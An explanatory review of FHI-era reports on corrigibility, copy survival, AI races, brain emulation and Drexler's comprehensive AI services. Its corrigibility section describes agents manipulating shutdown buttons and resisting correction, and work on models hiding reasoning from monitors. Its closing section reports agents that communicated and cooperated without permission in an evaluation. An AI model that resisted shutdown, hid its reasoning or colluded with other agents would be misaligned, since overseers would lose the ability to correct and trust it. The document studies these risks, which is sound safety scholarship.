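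The second problem is that the agent can gain by "managing the news". Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The unpressed case is then worth 10, and the correction makes the pressed case worth 10 too.

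This is the lottery trick again, and it works here because the 2015 correction is an average taken before the coin lands, while the 2010 correction compares worlds that already share the same result. Under the 2010 rule, if the button had some small chance of failing, shutdown after tails would be worth 0 and the arm would gain nothing. The 2010 report therefore had a safeguard that was missing from the variant in the better-known 2015 paper.

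In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) later developed a family of these methods. Some make rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence the event, and others make the agent behave as if an event could never happen.

More recent work has moved away from a simple correction term. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 conditions in every situation if the agent maximises its discounted future reward. It proposes separate rewards ranked in strict order, with safety first.

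Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) keeps a single reward but makes the agent ignore future rewards. The agent can refuse any change to its goals without losing reward, so it has no reason to give up reward to sabotage a change. Its reward for an action is what it predicts it would have earned under its original goal if it had refused all changes, plus a small bonus for accepting them. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, which only covers agents that give some weight to future rewards. The method worked in simple grid worlds, and a prompt-only version made language models less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor. Like Armstrong's correction, the method rewards the agent as if the intervention had not happened.

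Researchers also dispute whether such methods are needed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual arguments do not show that an AI would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Self-preservation helps with many goals, but an AI may also have goals that a catastrophe would ruin. He adds that some proposed solutions make AI perform much worse. Drexler goes further in #2019-1 and doubts that a single utility-maximising agent is the right model of advanced AI.

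### Surviving forever through backup copies

Anything with a fixed chance of destruction in each period will eventually be destroyed. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (#2012-1), ask whether copying can prevent this. They assume that each copy has the same chance μ of being lost in a period, that losses are independent, and that surviving copies quickly replace lost ones. The chance of losing all N copies in one period is then μ to the power N.

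The chance of surviving forever is the product of the chances of surviving each period:

(1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

If N never grows, every factor is the same number below 1, so the product shrinks to zero. The product stays above zero if every factor is above zero and the chances of total loss, μ^N(t), have a finite sum.

Logarithmic growth in the number of copies is enough if the logarithm's base is small enough. If N(t) is the logarithm of t to base a, then μ^N(t) equals t to the power log_a(μ). The sum of these powers over t is finite when the exponent is below −1, which is true exactly when a is less than 1/μ. With a larger base, the number of copies grows too slowly.

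For example, if μ is 0.1, the base must be below 10. With ln(t) + 1 copies, the chance of surviving forever is then about 86%. Most of the danger comes at the start, with a 10% chance of losing the only copy in the first period and a 2% chance of total loss in the second. After a million periods, the formula gives only 14.8 copies. Since the number of copies must be whole, the chance of survival is really about 76% if one rounds down and 88% if one rounds up.

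The "+ 1" is needed because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Taken literally, the report's own formula starts with no copies and therefore no chance of survival. Adding a constant fixes this without affecting whether the sum is finite.

The formula for the copying rate has a clearer mistake. If a fraction μ of the copies disappears, a fraction 1 − μ survives, so in the long run each survivor must become 1/(1 − μ) copies on average. With μ at 0.1, that is 1.11. Sandberg and Armstrong use μ in place of 1 − μ and get a limit of 10. Their formula also wrongly implies that safer copies need to be copied more. But their conclusion that the required rate has an upper limit is still correct.

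They also overstate how many copies are needed when each copy's risk falls in proportion to t^−α, with α between 0 and 1. They say that the number must still grow logarithmically, but a fixed number is enough. With α at 0.9 and two copies, the chance of losing both falls in proportion to t^−1.8, which has a finite sum.

The weakest assumption is that copies are destroyed independently. More copies can make up for partial correlation. If half the copies always share the same fate, one needs only about twice as many. But some risks could destroy every copy at once. If such a risk is one in a million per period and μ is 0.1, six copies already bring the independent risk down to the same level, so further copies hardly help. The chance of lasting a million periods is then at most 37%, and the chance of lasting forever is zero.

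Sandberg and Armstrong accept this limit. They suggest also backing up the systems that manage the copies, but they expect outside risks shared by all the copies to dominate eventually. The last of these risks may be that matter can't store information indefinitely. The theorem shows that relatively few copies can protect against independent losses, but it doesn't show that anyone could live forever.

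### Racing to build the first AI

*Racing to the precipice* (#2013-1) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a **capability** c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of **safety** s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Here μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, and is unrelated to the chance of losing a copy.

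The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the **enmity** between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The authors look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing only its own safety level.

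Take two teams with capabilities 1.5 and 1, and let μ be 2 and e be 1.

If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each weighs the slightly better chance of winning that comes from reducing safety against the slightly higher risk of disaster if it wins. The two balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), which is 1 here, so there is no risk.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For the leader this is 1.5/2 = 0.75, which means a 25% chance of disaster.

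If both teams know everything, the second team can still overcome the leader's advantage of 0.5 by setting its safety more than 0.5 below the leader's. To deter this, the leader lowers its own safety to its advantage divided by e, which here is 0.5. The chance of disaster is now 50%.

Averaging over all possible capabilities, with μ still at 2, the report's formulas give these chances of disaster:

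| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the danger because it makes losing more painful. Adding teams usually raises the danger too, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from being careless, and because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. Information also raises the danger, because teams that know they are weak, or that the race is close, have more reason to cut corners.

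Extra teams can, however, make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case only a weak winner takes risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 10 and e at 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know is also too strong. According to the body of the report, full information can be safer than private information when μ and e are both low. For two teams with μ at 0.4 and e at 0.5, the risk is 73% with full information and 82% with private information. A referee might have asked for a more careful abstract and for correct error terms, which the report gives as the same order as the terms it keeps.

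The model's most questionable assumption is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, instead assume that a higher score only improves the odds of winning. They find that public information is then less dangerous than private information, unless small leads are nearly decisive. Teams that learn they are close still cut corners, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and the second effect is usually larger. The original model also shows the second effect. If the capabilities in the example were 1.9 and 0.4, the leader would be completely safe with full information but would run a 5% risk with private information.

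Another limitation is that each team chooses its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can keep changing their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Each can slow down on the understanding that the other will too. This restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 report's suggestion that secrecy might help when capability or enmity was high.

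An experiment with a related game also offers some evidence that competition drives risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe kind after their opponent had done so, or when they were falling behind. But these analyses were exploratory, and the risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas in the 2013 model a disaster hurts everyone. The report's warning about rivalry has held up better than its more surprising claim about information.

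### Anthropics and existential hope

Armstrong's two anthropic reports, #2012-2 and #2017-1, are about agents who don't know which of several observers they are. A standard example is Sleeping Beauty, whom experimenters wake once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Philosophers disagree about whether she should put the chance of heads at a half or a third when she wakes. Armstrong instead asks what she should do. Suppose at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, she should pay up to 67p, because tails means two winning tickets. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she should pay up to 50p. The right decision depends on what she values, and she can make it without settling the probability, though this may not satisfy readers who want to know what she should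 believe.

#2012-3 applies game theory to the "unilateralist's curse", in which several agents can each act alone and the one who most overestimates the benefits is the likeliest to act.

In #2015-1, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large part of the future's expected value. They define "existential hope" as the chance of the opposite, an event that greatly increases expected value. If a dictatorship took over the world and cut the chance of a good future from 50% to 5%, that would be an existential catastrophe even if people later overthrew it. The definition covers more than extinction, but applying it requires a view about what is valuable and how likely each future is.

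## What did the two long reports argue, and how have they aged?

The two longest reports in the series each describe a route to very capable machine intelligence. #2008-3 is about copying a human brain into software, and #2019-1 is about getting general intelligence from many AI systems that each do a limited job. Respondents to FHI's 2011 survey were still fairly evenly split between brain-like and artificial designs. As of 2026, artificial designs are far ahead, so #2008-3 is mainly of interest as a forecast about neuroscience, while #2019-1 can be compared with today's AI industry.

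### How to copy a brain

*Whole brain emulation* grew out of a workshop that FHI held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, with experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. The idea is to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original.

For Sandberg and Bostrom, a simulation only has to reproduce what a system does, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal processes that cause it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

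The work has three stages:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve the brain chemically, slice it and image it. The workshop's consensus was that this needs a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less.
2. **Interpretation.** Software corrects distortions in the images, traces each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions between neurons) and estimates how each part behaves.
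3. **Simulation.** A computer runs the resulting model, together with a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom expect these last two to need only a tiny fraction of the computing power.

The plan requires an understanding of the brain's parts and how they affect one another, but not of how the whole brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brain activity is computable, or at least that any uncomputable part has no effect on behaviour, and that a practical computer could run the model. They leave aside whether an emulation would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original.

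The most important assumption in *Whole brain emulation* is **scale separation**, which means that at some level of detail, one can ignore everything smaller and still predict what happens at larger scales. An emulator of an old computer, for example, can keep track of the bits and ignore the electric currents. A turbulent fluid has no such level, because tiny movements affect large ones. The report accepts that if the brain has no such level either, emulation is infeasible.

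The report lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions, because nobody knew which would be enough. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants favoured levels 4 to 6.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The firing of neurons and the state of their connections | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
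| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1,000,000 | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |

The years are estimates of when there will be enough processing power to run a human brain in real time. The early dates assume that computing becomes ten times cheaper every 3.7 years, the past rate for supercomputers, and the late ones assume every 6.4 years, the rate for ordinary computers. The level 4 figure looks like a mistake, because the report's own inputs of 10^15 connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 steps per second multiply to 10^19. Correcting it would make the dates four to six years later.

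*Whole brain emulation* concludes that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. With a $1 million budget, this holds only on the faster trend. On the slower trend, it would take a $1 billion project, which would move the date from 2068 to about 2049.

### Where brain emulation stands now

The estimates of computing power have aged fairly well. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so the 2008 table implies that a level 4 emulation of a mouse brain needs about 10^15 operations per second and 8 terabytes of memory. Zanichelli and colleagues put the requirements lower, at about 10^14 operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes. One modern AI chip is fast enough for that, but holding the model in memory would take four to seven. The 2008 estimate of the storage needed for a detailed image of a human brain, about a billion terabytes,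 is within a factor of three of theirs.

Sandberg and Bostrom were less accurate about what would hold the field back. They thought the most likely constraints were computing power and funding for large scanning facilities. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project, the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate straight away, and thought that existing computers could run a honey bee's brain at a fairly coarse level. Eighteen years later, nobody has fully emulated *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, even though its wiring was first mapped in 1986. Some models reproduce part of the worm's behaviour, but when Zanichelli and colleagues rated models of several animals on ten features, such as learning and the accuracy of the wiring, none scored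 highly on all ten.

Mapping the brain's structure has gone well. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Researchers now have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, of adult fruit fly brains. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system made by the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and partners. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

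A full map of a mammal's brain is much further off. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. A similar-sized piece of human brain contains some 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked only 104 of them. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people check the map would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. Newer AI methods make far fewer errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that these methods bring the cost of checking down to about the cost of imaging.

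The larger problem is that a wiring map doesn't fully determine what a brain does. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the fly map gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out their exact strengths, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. After the map's release, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault found that in most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect, the behaviour came from added training and didn't depend on the fly's wiring. A simpler model from 2024 is more impressive because it produced some simple fly behaviours even though it gave every neuron the same properties and used a single adjustable constant for the strength of all connections.

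Measuring activity in living brains would supply much of the missing information, but the best recordings so far capture only about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain or about half of the worm's neurons at once, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes. *Whole brain emulation* said that working out from scans how neurons function would need a "research push". This has turned out to be the hardest part of the project, and scale separation is still an untested assumption because researchers don't yet know which biological details matter.

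*State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". Human emulation by mid-century is therefore still possible, but it looks optimistic given that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. AI has since overtaken emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom had noted it might.

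### General intelligence as a set of services

In 1966 I. J. Good suggested that machines that could design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later discussions, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), often imagined this as one AI agent that keeps improving itself. In *Reframing superintelligence*, Drexler accepts that there could be an explosion but doubts that it needs such an agent. His argument has five steps:

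1. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building tests and searching for better network designs. None of them needs a system that can do everything.
2. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too.
3. Each automated task speeds up research, which leads to better AI, which can automate more tasks. The improvement takes place across the whole research process, so no system has to rewrite itself.
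4. Developing a new AI service is also a service. A set of services that includes this one can keep extending itself to new tasks, so the set has general intelligence even if no part of it does.
5. A self-improving agent would therefore add little of value, while being harder to build and more dangerous.

He calls this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A service is a task done for a client, typically with a bounded result, bounded resources and bounded time. The bounds matter because the usual worry about intelligent agents is that almost any open-ended goal gives them a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. A system that only has to finish a small job with few resources would waste effort by doing so.

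Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system turns one text into another and then stops. It would benefit from knowing chemistry, history and psychology, perhaps at a superhuman level, but training it to be both good and efficient would push it to use that knowledge only for translating. So a system can know a great deal without having plans for the world. Translation is an easy case, though, because each job is short and has a clear end, unlike running a company. *Reframing superintelligence* admits that it is an open question how many tasks are like translation.

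The argument also separates learning from acting. A person learns while working, but a released AI system can be fixed software. Developers can collect the experience of thousands of copies, as makers of self-driving cars do, then train a new version centrally and test it before release. This gives them more control than they would have over a system that changes itself.

The report claims that AI research already works by gradual automation, that its products already provide services, and that this pattern can continue up to superintelligence. It also recommends that developers deliberately stick to the pattern because it is safer. Drexler thinks it fortunate that the safer path is the one the field is already on, since people are more likely to adopt a safety strategy that doesn't slow them down. But if this description of the field is wrong, the recommendation is harder to follow. If agents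 turn out to be more profitable than services, for example, developers who stick to services will give up profit.

### The risks that Drexler concedes

*Reframing superintelligence* has a chapter on the risks of CAIS, some of them severe, and Drexler never claims that CAIS would be safe in itself. Advanced services would make it easier to build dangerous self-improving agents, and Drexler expects someone to build them unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. Services would also help criminals and hostile governments, disrupt jobs and privacy, and supply people with harmful, addictive products. All this might happen sooner than people expect, since automated research could move fast.

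He hopes the world will already have very capable services for security and monitoring by the time any such agents appear. This depends on the services coming first and on people using them for defence.

### Objections and answers

**Agents may outcompete services.** A client with a long-term goal might prefer a single system that pursues it over a collection of services that needs constant direction. Drexler replies that people value AI for what it does for them, and that the services could include stable agents for particular tasks. He also expects competition to push people to delegate fast tactical decisions but not strategic ones, where speed matters less and humans have time to evaluate advice.

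This answer is partly true by definition. *Reframing superintelligence* says that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence), so anything a useful agent could do counts as a possible service. That makes the model hard to refute. Its more testable claims are that developers will build broad systems from specialised parts and that they have little incentive to build general agents.

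**Integrated systems may beat modular ones.** By 2019 some of the most striking results in AI came from networks that learned a whole task without separate parts for subtasks. Drexler doubted that this would scale to general abilities. Transferring skills even between similar video games was difficult, so he saw no reason to train one system both to drive and to make witty conversation. He also argued that specialised parts can learn what a single task rarely teaches. A system that learns only from driving would seldom see children chase balls, for example, though they do it all the time in playgrounds.

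This was his least successful prediction. Large language models learned translation, programming and conversation together in a single network. Four years later, Drexler acknowledged that they were very different from anything he had anticipated. He said they weakened his case against unitary systems "significantly (but not decisively)", and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still believed his abstract model fitted well, because developers were adapting general models to particular jobs, and he still saw no good argument for powerful unitary agents.

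His other two reports are on related themes. #2015-3 explores how to get safe answers from superintelligent systems by limiting what each one knows and dividing broad tasks among them. #2021-3 proposes that AI systems could store and share knowledge in a language-like form made of neural network representations instead of words.

**A system of services may come to act like an agent.** Drexler answers that a group of rational agents doesn't have to behave as if it had a single utility function of the kind Armstrong assumed in #2010-1. An economy accumulates resources and improves its technology, but it has no will. Still, *Reframing superintelligence* concedes that interacting services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that no sharp boundary separates agents from other systems. Drexler's answer shows that a collection of services need not become an agent, but doesn't rule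 out the possibility.

### How well does the model fit 2026?

Drexler's account of AI research fits events best. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. This happened as laboratories automated one task after another, and no single program has rewritten itself into superintelligence. Laboratories also use large groups of systems for large problems. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A coordinated group like this is closer to what Drexler described than to a single superintelligent system.

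But the members of the pool were agents, and the leading companies' main products are now general-purpose models that act as agents. Customers evidently find them valuable. Most of these agents do limited tasks for a client, so Drexler could still call them services, and they are not the self-modifying agents he thought pointless. Even so, his claim about incentives looks doubtful, because once a company has a general model, giving it tools and longer tasks is often easier than assembling a set of specialists.

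The separation between development and use has also become less clear. *Reframing superintelligence* describes stable products that are separate from a dedicated development process, but companies now use much the same kind of general model for both. A flaw in such a model could therefore affect the work on its successor, a risk the separation was supposed to reduce.

Drexler's claim about collusion matters most for safety, because he wanted to use AI systems to check one another. He argued that collusion is fragile when many systems have different knowledge and opposing roles, when they keep no memory between tasks, and when any one critic can expose the rest. An August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, found that large numbers of supposedly isolated agents had communicated and cooperated without permission. Those agents all came from one developer and were in the same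 evaluation, so they probably lacked the diversity that Drexler recommended. The case shows that having many agents is not enough to prevent collusion, and that developers can't assume the other safeguards will be in place, but it doesn't refute his design.
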